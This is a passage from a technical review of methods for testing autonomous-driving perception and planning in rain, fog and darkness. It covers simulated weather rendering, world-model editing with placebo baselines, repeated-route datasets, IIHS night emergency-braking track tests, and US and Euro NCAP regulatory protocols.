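The first part is the falling drops. Wang, Zhang and Chen fitted curves to measured rain to obtain the number of drops in a cubic metre of air, the spread of their diameters and their speed. A drop of diameter D millimetres falls at

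V = −0.342 D² + 3.379 D + 0.340 metres per second

A drop 0.8 millimetres in diameter falls at about 2.8 metres per second and leaves a streak 14 centimetres long during the simulated exposure of 0.05 seconds. The streak's opacity is the drop's diameter divided by the streak's length, or about 0.6%. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the streak would be about 3 centimetres long and five times as opaque, so the same rain looks different in images from cameras with different exposure times. At 8.5 millimetres of rain an hour, individual drops are too small to see beyond about 3 metres, and the simulator replaces the more distant ones with a thin haze.

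The published values allow a check on the calibration. The rain rate is the volume of water that falls through a horizontal surface in a given time:

rain rate = N × (π/6) × mean of D³V

where N is the number of drops per cubic metre. The last column below applies this formula to the fitted curves and converts the result to millimetres per hour.

| Stated rain rate | Drops per cubic metre | Mean diameter | Rate calculated from the drops |
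|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mm/h | 271 | 0.72 mm | 0.8 mm/h |
| 8.5 mm/h | 1,190 | 0.81 mm | 6.6 mm/h |
| 12.0 mm/h | 1,710 | 0.89 mm | 11.0 mm/h |

The simulated drops contain somewhat less water than labeled, perhaps because a smooth curve misses a few large drops that hold much of the water. The levels are in the right order, and their values are far closer to physical units than a severity level from 1 to 5.

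The second part makes the street look wet. An image network darkens the scene and adds reflections to the road, and the software then refits the background Gaussians to the changed images. The paper does not describe rain rate as an input to this network, so the road presumably looks equally wet at 1.2 and 12 millimetres an hour. It also does not describe drops on the lens or loss of tyre grip. The highest rain rate is far below that of the downpour Smith and colleagues recorded.

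### UniAD in simulated rain

Wang, Zhang and Chen then tested the end-to-end driving model UniAD in a closed loop on the reconstructed streets. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle while both travel at 5 metres per second. In the other, the ego vehicle approaches a stationary vehicle from 40 metres away at 10 metres per second. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and the table gives the lowest value in each run. The comfort score is the share of frames in which acceleration, turning and similar quantities stayed within set limits.

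| Scenario | Rain | Collision | Lowest time to collision | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Clear | No | 0.110 s | 0.500 |
| Cut-in | 1.2 mm/h | No | 0.151 s | 0.571 |
| Cut-in | 8.5 mm/h | Yes | 0 s | not reported |
| Cut-in | 12.0 mm/h | Yes | 0 s | not reported |
| Stationary vehicle | Clear | No | 0.246 s | 0.881 |
| Stationary vehicle | 1.2 mm/h | No | 0.263 s | 0.875 |
| Stationary vehicle | 8.5 mm/h | No | 0.175 s | 0.854 |
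| Stationary vehicle | 12.0 mm/h | No | 0.253 s | 0.805 |

The cut-in results suggest a failure threshold between 1.2 and 8.5 millimetres of rain an hour, but UniAD nearly crashed in clear weather too. Its time to collision there was 0.11 seconds, which at a closing speed of 1 metre per second is a gap of 11 centimetres. With so little margin, almost any disturbance of the images could cause a crash, and the paper gives one result per setting, without repeats. Wang, Zhang and Chen observed that the ego vehicle generally drove faster in rain than in clear weather between the first and fourth seconds, which fits a late reaction to the other vehicle.

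In the scenario with the stationary vehicle, only the comfort score fell with every increase in rain. The time to collision was slightly longer in the heaviest rain than in clear weather, and the share of UniAD's planned points that would have caused a collision was lowest at 8.5 millimetres of rain an hour. The researchers also report that the ego vehicle accelerated and braked later in rain. This delay is a more direct sign of poor perception than the mixed safety scores.

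The clear run also used a 3D scene, so reconstruction errors alone should not explain the difference. But the rainy runs also had a different background, because the image network altered it before the software fitted it again. A fifth run with the altered background and no falling drops would show how much of the effect comes from each part.

The paper's detection test comes closer to this stepwise design. Two object detectors processed the original images of two junctions, then the reconstructed scenes, then those scenes with rain added. For cars, confidence differed little between the original and reconstructed images. As the rain increased, confidence for a distant, dark car fell from roughly 0.6–0.8 to about 0.4, while confidence for a nearby, light-coloured car stayed at about 0.85. The effect of the same rain varied with the car's distance and colour, although the test covers only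 a handful of vehicles.

### Harder light with more traffic

Li and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD at four levels of difficulty. They ran each model 50 times at each level, for up to 20 seconds per run. The other vehicles react to the ego vehicle, unlike the recorded traffic in *DriveE2E*. The driving scores below range from 0 to 1.

| Level | Light | Agents within 50 m | Behaviour of the other vehicles | UniAD | VAD |
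|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Clear day | 1 to 3 | Steady lane keeping | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Medium | Day or overcast | 4 to 8 | Yielding, smooth lane changes | 0.540 | 0.450 |
| Hard | Dusk, dawn or heavy overcast | 9 to 15 | Close cut-ins, busy junctions | 0.380 | 0.250 |
| Extreme | Night or blinding glare | More than 15 | Sudden braking, aggressive swerving | 0.195 | 0.120 |

UniAD loses 53 points on a 100-point scale between the easiest and hardest levels, and VAD loses 56. No part of these losses can be attributed to darkness, because the number and behaviour of agents also change at every level. In the NoCrash results, dense traffic did far more harm than new weather, which suggests that traffic could account for much of the loss here.

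The night runs may also take place on different streets from the daytime runs. The paper describes how to relight the inserted vehicles but not how to turn a daytime background into a night one, and its source recordings include dusk, night and overcast drives. To isolate the effect of light, a tester would need to relight one background and keep the same vehicles, starting positions and behaviour settings. The tester could also use the same simulator with two light levels and two traffic levels to measure how darkness and dense traffic interact.

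The level scores show that UniAD stays ahead of VAD as the test becomes harder, at least on this mixture of changes.

### Drawing the scene with a world model

A world model does not need a 3D reconstruction of each street. It learns from millions of recorded clips how driving video looks and how it changes as the vehicle moves. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, describe such a model from the British company Wayve, which trained it on about 25 million two-second clips from Britain, the United States and Germany. It produces video for up to five cameras in three steps:

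1. An operator specifies the ego vehicle's speed and path curvature, boxes for the positions and sizes of other agents, the road layout, and labels for weather and time of day.
2. The network starts from random noise in a compressed form of the video and removes the noise in 50 steps, guided by these inputs.
3. A decoder turns the compressed result into images.

To edit a real recording, the operator compresses it, adds some noise and runs the network to remove the noise, guided by a label for different weather or another time of day. Traces of the original sunlight may remain if little noise is added. Adding more allows larger changes to the light, but the network can then also redraw a parked car or a road sign.

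If the operator supplies only a label for night, the network has to generate the traffic itself and may produce the emptier streets typical of night recordings, so the test would no longer be matched. Supplying the agents' bounding boxes for every frame prevents much of this change in traffic. But the boxes omit some details that affect driving, such as which way a pedestrian is looking.

### Demonstrations and company claims

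Russell and colleagues show one recorded drive in sunshine, rain and snow, at sunset and at night. These pictures show that the control over weather and time of day works on selected examples. The published measurements, however, cover 1,024 samples that GAIA-2 generated from scratch, not edited recordings. The team measured image quality, motion and the overlap between the requested agent boxes and the objects in the video, and reports that all of these improved during training. The team reports no test of a driving model in different weather and acknowledges occasional inconsistencies, particularly in long or complex scenes.

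Wayve's next model, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and was trained on ten times as much data. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the company offers controlled visual changes for robustness tests. Wayve says that early studies found simulated results close to real driving and that the rate of rejected synthetic tests fell fivefold. The article gives no correlation, number of scenes or breakdown by weather for these claims. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to validate the use of such models in safety evaluation.

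Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces both camera and lidar data. Engineers can control the ego vehicle's actions and the scene layout, including other road users, and can set the weather and time of day with written prompts. Waymo's examples show scenes at six times of day from dawn to night and in five kinds of weather. The company says its model stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one, where Gaussian splatting breaks down because the cameras never recorded parts of the street.

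In a weather test, a vehicle may take a different path in rain and so enter a part of the scene where the images are poorer. Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of image accuracy on such routes, or of its driving system's performance in the changed weather. It also does not report whether generated fog weakens the lidar signal according to the Beer-Lambert law. A network that learned to generate lidar data from examples may not follow that law.

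### The placebo re-render

If a planner does worse on a generated night video than on the real daytime recording, the cause may be the darkness or the generator, which can blur a sign or make a car flicker in any weather. To separate the two, the tester generates the recorded scene again under its original conditions and uses this placebo re-render as the baseline.

The figures for this comparison come from *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study with researchers from Waymo. Its world model received the road map, the agents' boxes, the ego vehicle's motion, a rain label and the sun's direction, calculated from the time, date and place. An end-to-end planner then processed real and generated clips of 5,000 random scenes. The path error is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, up to five seconds ahead.

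| Input | Path error | Scenes that passed the behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.755 | not applicable |
| Generated, same conditions | 0.859 | 69.6% |
| Generated, rain | 0.874 | 69.3% |
| Generated, night | 0.876 | 67.7% |
| Generated, no agent boxes | 1.122 | 55.3% |

Night raises the path error by 16% compared with real video, but by only 2% compared with the placebo. The video generation itself accounts for about 86% of the apparent effect of night and 88% of the apparent effect of rain.

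The behaviour test checks whether the planner reacts differently to a real clip and its generated version. The planner can produce several paths for one input, so Wang, Yang and colleagues drew ten paths for each version and measured how far apart the two sets were. They then shuffled the 20 paths into two random groups 1,000 times. A scene failed if fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a larger distance than the split between real and generated. About 95% of scenes would pass if generation made no difference, but only about 70% did, even when the generated version kept the original conditions.

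With 5,000 scenes per condition, the difference between two such percentages has an unpaired standard error of about 0.9 points. The 2.0-point drop for night is therefore close to the range that chance could produce, and the 0.3-point drop for rain is well within that range. Results for each scene would allow a more precise paired calculation.

These small effects do not establish that the planner drives safely at night. The images were only 128 by 128 pixels. If a camera of that resolution covers 50 degrees, a pedestrian half a metre wide at 50 metres is one to two pixels across, so darkness can remove little detail. Random scenes also include many in which the planner only has to follow the road. The test was open-loop and treated the recorded path as correct in all conditions, so slowing sensibly in rain would count as an error.

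Reconstruction can pass the same kind of check with a smaller loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues report that UniAD's path error was 0.76 metres on real images and 0.82 metres on DecoupleGS renderings of the same scenes. On three other simulators it was between 0.94 and 1.15 metres. If darkness changed the path error by 0.05 metres, that effect would be smaller than the error added by rendering in any of the four simulators, so the baseline has to come from the same simulator as the dark scenes. Li and colleagues also compare the simulators by UniAD's closed-loop driving score, which was highest in DecoupleGS. This score is weaker evidence of realism, because a simulator that makes driving too easy would also produce high scores.

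### Checking that only the weather changed

The placebo measures how much generation itself disturbs the planner, but it may miss errors that appear only when the weather changes. In Wang, Zhang and Chen's comparison of image editors, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image added an umbrella above a pedestrian when it made a scene rainy, and only in the left camera's view. The researchers had explicitly told it to preserve the content. A re-render in dry weather would probably not have revealed this error.

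A tester can look for such changes by detecting and tracking every agent before and after the edit, then comparing their positions frame by frame. A common measure is intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. A shift of a given size lowers this score more for small objects than for large ones. If an edit moves a pedestrian 20 pixels wide sideways by 5 pixels, the score is 15/25, or 60%, while the same shift gives 195/205, or 95%, for a car 200 pixels wide. An average taken mostly over large cars can therefore stay high even when a pedestrian has moved.

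In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a weather editor using this overlap for lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles. They warn against calculating it between a clear and a bad-weather video. If the detector finds no pedestrian in the rainy version, the editor may have erased the pedestrian, or the rain may have hidden them, as real rain would. They therefore calculate the overlap when the editor reproduces the video in its original weather. This gives a cleaner training signal, but it doesn't show whether the editor preserves the scene when it adds rain. For a test set, people can inspect the disputed frames, with the agents' boxes from the original recording drawn over the edited images.

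Depth and lane geometry need a similar distinction. Software can estimate the depth at each pixel and the path of the lanes in both versions, and buildings, poles and kerbs should stay where they were. But Ning and colleagues point out that piled-up snow and reflections in puddles change the apparent shape of the road, so a difference there may be correct. In a reconstructed scene, the software has the positions of the inserted vehicles and can calculate depth directly, so the check depends less on a detector that may fail in rain.

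Preservation scores also favor editors that change too little, and an editor that returned the original video would score perfectly. *muSync-GS* (2026) notes that milder edits score higher on its own measure, even when the requested weather is less visible. In *AutoWeather4D* (2026), another editor kept hard shadows from the original sunlight in fog, rain and snow. A driving model tested on such images might still be reacting to the sun. Testers therefore need to measure how strong the weather is as well as how well the scene is preserved, for instance by checking whether contrast falls with distance as the stated visibility requires.

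Comparing edited images with real ones can show whether the weather looks right, but common realism scores compare whole collections of images or clips, not individual scenes. GSRAIN's Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) was 149 against real rainy images, compared with 156 and 158 for two other methods, but this score doesn't measure whether pedestrians are in the right places. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that a related score for video barely changed, from 40 to 39, when they withheld the agents' boxes, even though cars then appeared in the wrong places. The same score rose to 493 for night, largely because the real collection had few night clips.

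A more specific check is to re-render a night recording as night. The road and traffic stay the same, so any change in the planner's behaviour comes from the difference between real and generated darkness. The average in *Drive&Gen* cannot isolate this change, because it combines all recording conditions and most of the clips come from dry days.

An editor that can both add and remove rain, such as RealWeather, allows another control. Let W be the extra error that real rain causes and A the extra error that generated images cause. Error increases by W + A from real clear video to generated rain, and by W − A from generated clear video to real rain. The average of the two increases is W, provided that A is about equal in both directions and the two sets of scenes are similarly difficult.

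## Repeated drives and track tests in real darkness and weather

Testers can avoid image-editing errors by waiting for real darkness and rain. On a public road, they drive the same route again, but the traffic is different. On a test track, they can repeat the traffic too, but only in a few simple scenes, usually with a single dummy pedestrian or car.

### The same roads on different days

Between May 2014 and December 2015, researchers at the University of Oxford drove one route through the city about 100 times for the Oxford RobotCar dataset. They drove in sun, rain, snow and darkness, and roadworks changed parts of the route.

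Later datasets follow the same plan. *Boreas* (2022) describes a year of drives, mostly along one route near the University of Toronto. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to new and harder roads. *Ithaca365* (2022) covers a route in Ithaca, New York. *ACDC* (2021) uses pairs of single images instead of whole drives, and each pair shows the same place in bad and normal conditions. The table's figures for Boreas come from *PhyMo* (2026), a later study that uses the recordings. Its dates for Ithaca365 come from *Memorize What Matters* (2024), which uses repeated drives to separate permanent objects from temporary ones.

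| Dataset | What the researchers repeated | Size | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boreas | Mainly one route | 44 drives, over 350 km, November 2020 to November 2021 | Sun, rain, falling snow, snow on the ground |
| Boreas Road Trip | Nine routes | 60 drives, 643 km | Different traffic, and on some routes different weather |
| Ithaca365 | One route of 15 km | 40 drives, August 2021 to March 2022 | Sun, rain, snow, night |
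| ACDC | Single places | 4,006 images in bad conditions, each with a normal one | Fog, night, rain, snow |

To compare two drives, the tester has to find the frames that show the same place. Boreas provides the vehicle's position to within centimetres, so software can match each frame from a sunny drive to the nearest frame from a snowy one. The camera takes ten images a second. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels 1.4 metres between images, so the nearest frame is at most 0.7 metres away along the road. The radar scans four times a second, so the nearest scan can be up to about 1.7 metres away.

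The vehicle also never follows exactly the same line twice. If it drives 30 centimetres further to the left, an object 10 metres ahead shifts by 1.7 degrees and one 50 metres ahead by 0.3 degrees. In the Boreas images, which are 2,448 pixels wide, these shifts are roughly 50 and 10 pixels if the lens covers about 80 degrees. Testers therefore cannot subtract one image from the other to find the effect of the snow. They have to run the perception software on both and compare its scores.

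### What still differs between two drives

Between repeated drives, buildings, kerbs and lane markings stay in place, but the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians change, so only the fixed parts of the street can be compared like for like. If a detector finds 90% of the cars on a sunny drive and 80% on a snowy one, the cars on the snowy drive may have been farther away. Comparing only cars at similar distances helps, but the cars may still differ in other ways.

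Snow falls when the trees are bare and the sun is low, so comparing a July drive with a January one also includes the effects of leaves that hide signs and snowbanks that narrow the road. Between drives, parked cars move and roadworks appear. Driving the route at noon and again that night avoids most seasonal differences.

People also drive more slowly in snow and leave longer gaps, so the camera records different speeds and distances. This affects open-loop tests of end-to-end models, which score a model's output against what the human driver did. A model that plans the same speed in snow as in clear weather could have a larger error in snow even if its cameras worked equally well in both.

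Testers can estimate the size of these differences by comparing drives in the same weather. *Memorize What Matters* selected ten Ithaca365 drives in similar conditions for a different purpose, nine of them between 19 November and 16 December 2021. Seven of the ten were cloudy, which gives 21 pairs to compare. The perception software's scores will differ somewhat within these pairs because of traffic, parked cars and small changes in the light. A drop in scores in snow is convincing only if it clearly exceeds this ordinary variation. The same-weather comparison serves as a control for real drives, as the placebo re-render does for generated ones.

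The number of drives also limits what a dataset can show about a weather condition. *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses Ithaca365 drives in sun, snow and darkness to test software that works out a vehicle's position from images. It takes one image per metre, with wider spacing on highways, to avoid counting the same place twice. At ten images a second, a 30-second wait at a red light could otherwise add 300 nearly identical images. Each test drive provides about 10,000 images, but there is only one test drive for each condition, so the darkness images cover many places but only one night. A standard error calculated from them would not show how much the result might change on another night with more traffic or a wet road.

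### How far perception falls

*Ithaca365* reports that performance differed significantly between weather conditions on four tasks: finding the road surface, estimating depth, outlining individual objects and locating them in three dimensions. The results for the road surface are the easiest to attribute to the weather, because the road was the same in every drive. The results for objects also depend on which cars and pedestrians were present during each drive.

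Lisus and colleagues found that many leading methods for tracking a vehicle's movement and position do well on simple roads but get much worse on harder ones. The drop comes from the road rather than the weather, similar to the first CARLA experiments, where a new town reduced performance more than new weather did.

ACDC has about 1,000 adverse images each for fog, night, rain and snow. Each image has hand-made pixel labels and a mask of the regions where the content is uncertain, because even a careful person cannot always tell what is behind fog or in deep shadow. The image of the same scene in normal conditions can reveal a wall that the fog hides, but not a pedestrian who was there only when the foggy image was taken.

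A tester needs labels for both images in a pair to calculate a paired loss, but *ACDC* provides them only for the adverse image. Many researchers instead compare a network's ACDC score with its score on Cityscapes, the clear-weather images it was trained on. The difference between these scores reflects changes in city and camera as well as weather. Labelling the normal images would remove most of this problem.

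All of these datasets allow only open-loop tests, so they cannot show whether a vehicle would leave the road in snow.

### Emergency braking at night

Researchers can run closed-loop tests in real darkness on a test track. Most published tests of this kind examine automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes when a collision is imminent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, drives cars towards a dummy that a machine pulls across the road. The dummy starts at the same point and moves at the same speed every time.

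In 2022 IIHS tested eight vehicles at night, once with high beams and once with low beams. Such a test keeps the road and the dummy the same and changes only the headlamp setting. According to *Automatic Emergency Braking With Pedestrian Detection Tested*, the vehicles' sensors ranged from a single camera to radar alone. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) summarises later IIHS results. On average, vehicles with low beams braked later at night than by day and lost less speed before the impact, while high beams made performance similar to daytime. This suggests that much of the loss at night came from too little light on the pedestrian. The measured effect of night therefore depends on the headlamp setting.

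Kidd and Spivey then varied two factors together, the street lighting and the dummy's clothing. They tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, a 2023 Mazda CX-5 and a 2023 Subaru Forester at 40 km/h. All three have forward-facing cameras, and two also have radar. The crossing had no lighting, 10 lux or 20 lux, the level that US guidelines recommend. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- white clothing
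- a highly reflective running jacket with black trousers
- black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints

The dummy crossed from the near side in some runs and from the far side in others. With low beams, Kidd and Spivey tested every combination of lighting, outfit and crossing direction. They also tested the dummy dressed in black with high beams and no street lighting.

The vehicles hit the dummy in 99 of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The table shows the average speed reduction with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

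| Vehicle | Clothing | No lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | Black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V | White | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Honda CR-V | Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5 | White | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

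The Subaru stopped before the dummy in every run except the one with reflective strips at 10 lux, where it still slowed by more than 80%. With high beams on and the dummy in black, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%. A car that slows by 30% from 40 km/h still hits the dummy at 28 km/h, with about half of its original kinetic energy.

### How lighting and clothing interact

For the Honda, compared with black clothing and no lighting, white clothing alone did not increase the speed reduction, and 10 lux of lighting alone increased it by 9 percentage points. Together they increased it by 95 points, an interaction of 86 points beyond their separate effects.

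In the Mazda, street lighting of 20 lux raised the speed reduction by 54 points when the dummy wore black but lowered it by 6 points when the dummy wore white. Across the four outfits, the average gain was 14 points for the Mazda and 25 for the Honda. The Honda's individual gains were 39 points for black, 62 for white and zero for the other two outfits. These averages are therefore of little use for predicting whether street lighting would make a particular pedestrian safer.

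Some of these numbers come from very few runs, since the 167 runs cover 39 combinations of vehicle, clothing and lighting, or about four each. With four runs, one failure to brake changes the average by 25 points. The Honda's apparent decline with white clothing, from 95% at 10 lux to 62% at 20 lux, could therefore come from one or two runs. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. They also stopped testing a combination early if the vehicle barely braked twice in a row or almost stopped twice in a row. This saves time but means that the combinations with the clearest early results get the fewest runs.

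The result for the reflective strips is much less likely to be due to chance. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them at any light level, although both braked for plain black clothing under at least some of the same conditions. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human form. Road workers wear similar strips, but usually on bright orange or yellow fabric, which the study did not test.

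The dummy itself could also be part of the problem. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* left changes of appearance out of its track tests because manufacturers train their perception software on real people and cars, while dummies imitate only the features that sensors need to recognise them. If a system fails after a tester changes the dummy's clothing, the dummy may no longer resemble a person to the sensor, even though a real person in the same clothes would. Recording dummies and people in the same outfits from a stationary car would help to show whether the clothing or the dummy caused the failure, without putting anyone at risk.

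The standard IIHS dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. In the institute's earlier night ratings, which used this dummy, the CR-V earned "advanced", the grade below the Forester's "superior". But with low beams and no street lighting, the CR-V did not slow at all for a dummy dressed entirely in black. IIHS does not explain the difference, and the tests may have differed in more than clothing, but a rating based on one outfit is still weak evidence of how a car will respond to pedestrians dressed differently.

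These collision rates also cannot be applied directly to a complete driving model. Emergency braking acts at the last moment, partly to avoid stopping for harmless objects. From 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared stops in about 7 metres, so the system can detect someone late and still stop in time, but with little margin. A driving model controls the speed continuously and can slow down for an unlit crossing before it has seen anyone. It may also have lidar or more cameras. But it has to turn, yield and follow signals in the dark, and a dummy crossing a straight track does not test any of these. The narrower finding that reflective strips can make a camera system miss a figure transfers most readily, because a driving model's perception might have the same weakness.

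### Simulated rain on the windscreen

Rain is harder to arrange than darkness, so the American Automobile Association (AAA) simulated it when testing driver-assistance systems in 2021. Engineers put a tank and a high-pressure pump in the cargo area and mounted a nozzle above the windscreen. The spray covered the whole windscreen, but Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, reports that none of it reached the road.

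The table combines the results in simulated rain from AAA's *Rained Out* with the results in ideal conditions from MotorBiscuit's *AAA Says Rain Hampers Driving Assistance Tech*.

| Test | Failure | Ideal conditions | Simulated rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead, 40 km/h | Collision | 0% | 17% |
| Stopped car ahead, 56 km/h | Collision | 0% | 33% |
| Lane keeping | Left the lane | 37% | 69% |

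The lane-keeping figures show why a baseline is needed to measure the effect of rain. The failure rate was 69% in the rain and 37% in ideal conditions, so the rain added 32 percentage points.

The water affected braking more at the higher speed. A car needs about twice the distance to brake from 56 km/h as from 40 km/h, so the same delay in recognising the stopped car is more likely to cause a collision. This would explain the difference even if the water disturbed the camera equally at both speeds.

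Because the road stayed dry, AAA measured the effect of water on the windscreen without any loss of grip. That makes the cause easier to identify than in natural rain, but the test probably understates the danger because it leaves out reflections, spray and longer braking distances. A radar unit in the front grille would presumably also have stayed dry. CARLA's rain setting, by contrast, changes the street and the air but leaves the lens clean. Combining the two results would still not give the effect of natural rain, because the effects that each test leaves out may interact.

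AAA also stamped a mixture of insects, dirt and water onto the windscreen and found only minor differences. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' street tests, mud on the windscreen made the original steering network fail every time. The two tests used different systems and different dirt, and the dirt's position in front of the camera may matter more than its amount.

### Fog and rain chambers

Natural fog is even harder to schedule than rain, and its density changes during a test. Cerema, a French public agency, produces fog and rain at full scale in a chamber called PAVIN in Clermont-Ferrand. Operators set the fog's visibility and droplet size and the rain's intensity, and instruments measure both the fog and the rain.

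Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin (2020) describe two types of artificial fog at PAVIN with different droplet size distributions. A tester can hold the visibility at 50 metres, for example, and switch between the two types to measure how much droplet size alone affects a lidar.

Fog varies slightly even in a chamber, so *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* records the exact visibility for every image in its chamber tests of a pedestrian detector. By the Beer-Lambert law, a 10% increase in visibility, from 20 to 22 metres, raises the remaining contrast of a pedestrian 20 metres away by almost a third, from 5% to 6.5% of the original. For a pedestrian 5 metres away, the contrast rises only from 47% to 51%.

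The study also adds simulated fog, matched to the recorded visibility, to an image of the pedestrian in the same position. This allows a direct comparison of chamber fog and simulated fog, which road recordings rarely allow because the pedestrian has moved on. The detector, a version of YOLO, was less accurate when pedestrians carried large objects, so the person's appearance mattered as well as the conditions, as in the IIHS tests.

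A chamber also limits the distance between the sensor and the target. Suppose the farthest pedestrian stands 25 metres away in fog with a visibility of 25 metres. This pedestrian keeps 5% of the contrast, the same share as one 100 metres away in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, but appears four times as tall in the image. A vehicle at 50 km/h would also reach the nearer pedestrian in 1.8 seconds and the farther one in 7.2 seconds. Developers therefore cannot convert a result in dense fog at short range directly into a limit for lighter fog on an open road.

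PRISSMA, a French project on automated vehicles, describes PAVIN as a static enclosure, well suited to testing sensors and perception software but less so to driving at speed. The European project ROADVIEW collected data both there and at CARISSMA, a German test site with a larger track. PAVIN produces heavier rain than CARISSMA, but over shorter distances. Cerema has since built another facility, PAVIN Extreme Weather, and scheduled its inauguration for October 2024. Cerema lists among its advantages its large dimensions, stable temperature and uniform natural and artificial lighting. Better control of the lighting could make it easier to measure how fog and darkness interact.

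### What the US braking rule requires

The United States has a rule that will make emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians compulsory on new light vehicles. It includes tests in darkness but none in rain or fog. The text is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online edition of the federal regulations. The conditions are narrow:

- **Light:** Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux, and tests in darkness allow at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. In darkness, testers use low beams and high beams separately.
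- **Low sun:** Testers do not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the vehicle's direction.
- **Weather:** Tests do not take place during rain or snow, or when fog or smoke affects visibility.
- **Road and sensors:** The road is dry and clean, and nothing covers the sensors.

The tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight, so the dark conditions apply only to the pedestrian tests. The vehicle has to avoid contact with the dummy, so the Mazda's average speed reduction of 84% with the dummy in black under 20 lux would not be enough.

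The road has a peak friction coefficient of 1.02. By the braking formula used earlier, a vehicle at 50 km/h needs just under 10 metres to stop on it, compared with about 20 on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a vehicle can stop in time in rain, even if its sensors work perfectly there. The rule does address one effect of bad weather indirectly, by requiring the system to detect when something blocks its sensors so much that it no longer meets the requirements, and then warn the driver.

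The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the rule in May 2024, with a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left the rule's future uncertain by April 2026. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The extension is not final, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents it as settled. The public has 60 days after the proposal's official publication to comment.

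NHTSA proposed a two-year extension of the automatic emergency braking deadline partly because model year 2025 vehicles did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. Its announcement gives no failure rates, so the size of the problem is unclear. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Either side can cite the poor braking in the dark, since it means that engineers have more work to do and that pedestrians would benefit from a binding requirement.

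### Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols

Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars for consumers in Europe. Its ratings are not a legal requirement, but manufacturers want good ones. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* explains that manufacturers could earn a high score on the earlier tests by tuning a system to a few fixed configurations, even if small, realistic changes made it perform much worse. The IIHS clothing results are an example of such sensitivity.

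The July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* divides tests into three groups. The standard range contains the basic scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing from the near side. The extended range varies the speeds and the point of impact. Robustness layers add complications to a scenario. Perez and colleagues list the layers for perception, which include darkness at 1 lux, glare from the sun or headlamps, rain, fog, dirt and ice.

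Test laboratories can check darkness on a track, but manufacturers often use data from public roads to support their claims about perception in other conditions. They use Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) to mark the conditions in which a system works for each type of road user and to describe their methods, which can include training data for the perception software, drives on public roads and track tests. Such evidence can cover far more rain and fog than a laboratory could wait for. But drives on public roads in different weather seldom match in other respects, so a high detection rate in rain may partly reflect easier roads or closer pedestrians. Training data can show that the software was exposed to rain, but not how well the vehicle responds to it.

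Perez and colleagues measured how much the layers that laboratories can test on a track affect a car's sensors. They mounted a production camera and a long-range radar on a car, used driving robots to repeat its path, and compared each sensor's output with the target car's true position, which satellite receivers measured to within 2 centimetres. A detection counted if it was within 5 metres of the target or within 15% of the target's distance. For each distance range up to 150 metres, they calculated the share of sensor outputs that contained the target.

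Darkness had the largest effect of any layer they tested. At night the camera detected the target less often and measured its distance and speed less accurately, while the radar's performance hardly changed. The tolerance for a detection was wide, so small errors in position cannot explain the missed cars. The test isolates perception better than the IIHS experiments because it does not depend on when the braking system activates. It is also narrower, covering only one camera, one radar and car targets.

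Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by tuning the control software, without buying better sensors. This fits the results for changes in the target's speed or path, which had little effect on either sensor. It is less convincing for darkness, because control software cannot react to a pedestrian or car that the camera misses unless the radar detects it. The conclusion also does not extend to rain and fog, which the study did not test but which Perez and colleagues expect to affect perception significantly.

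## What crash and fleet records can show

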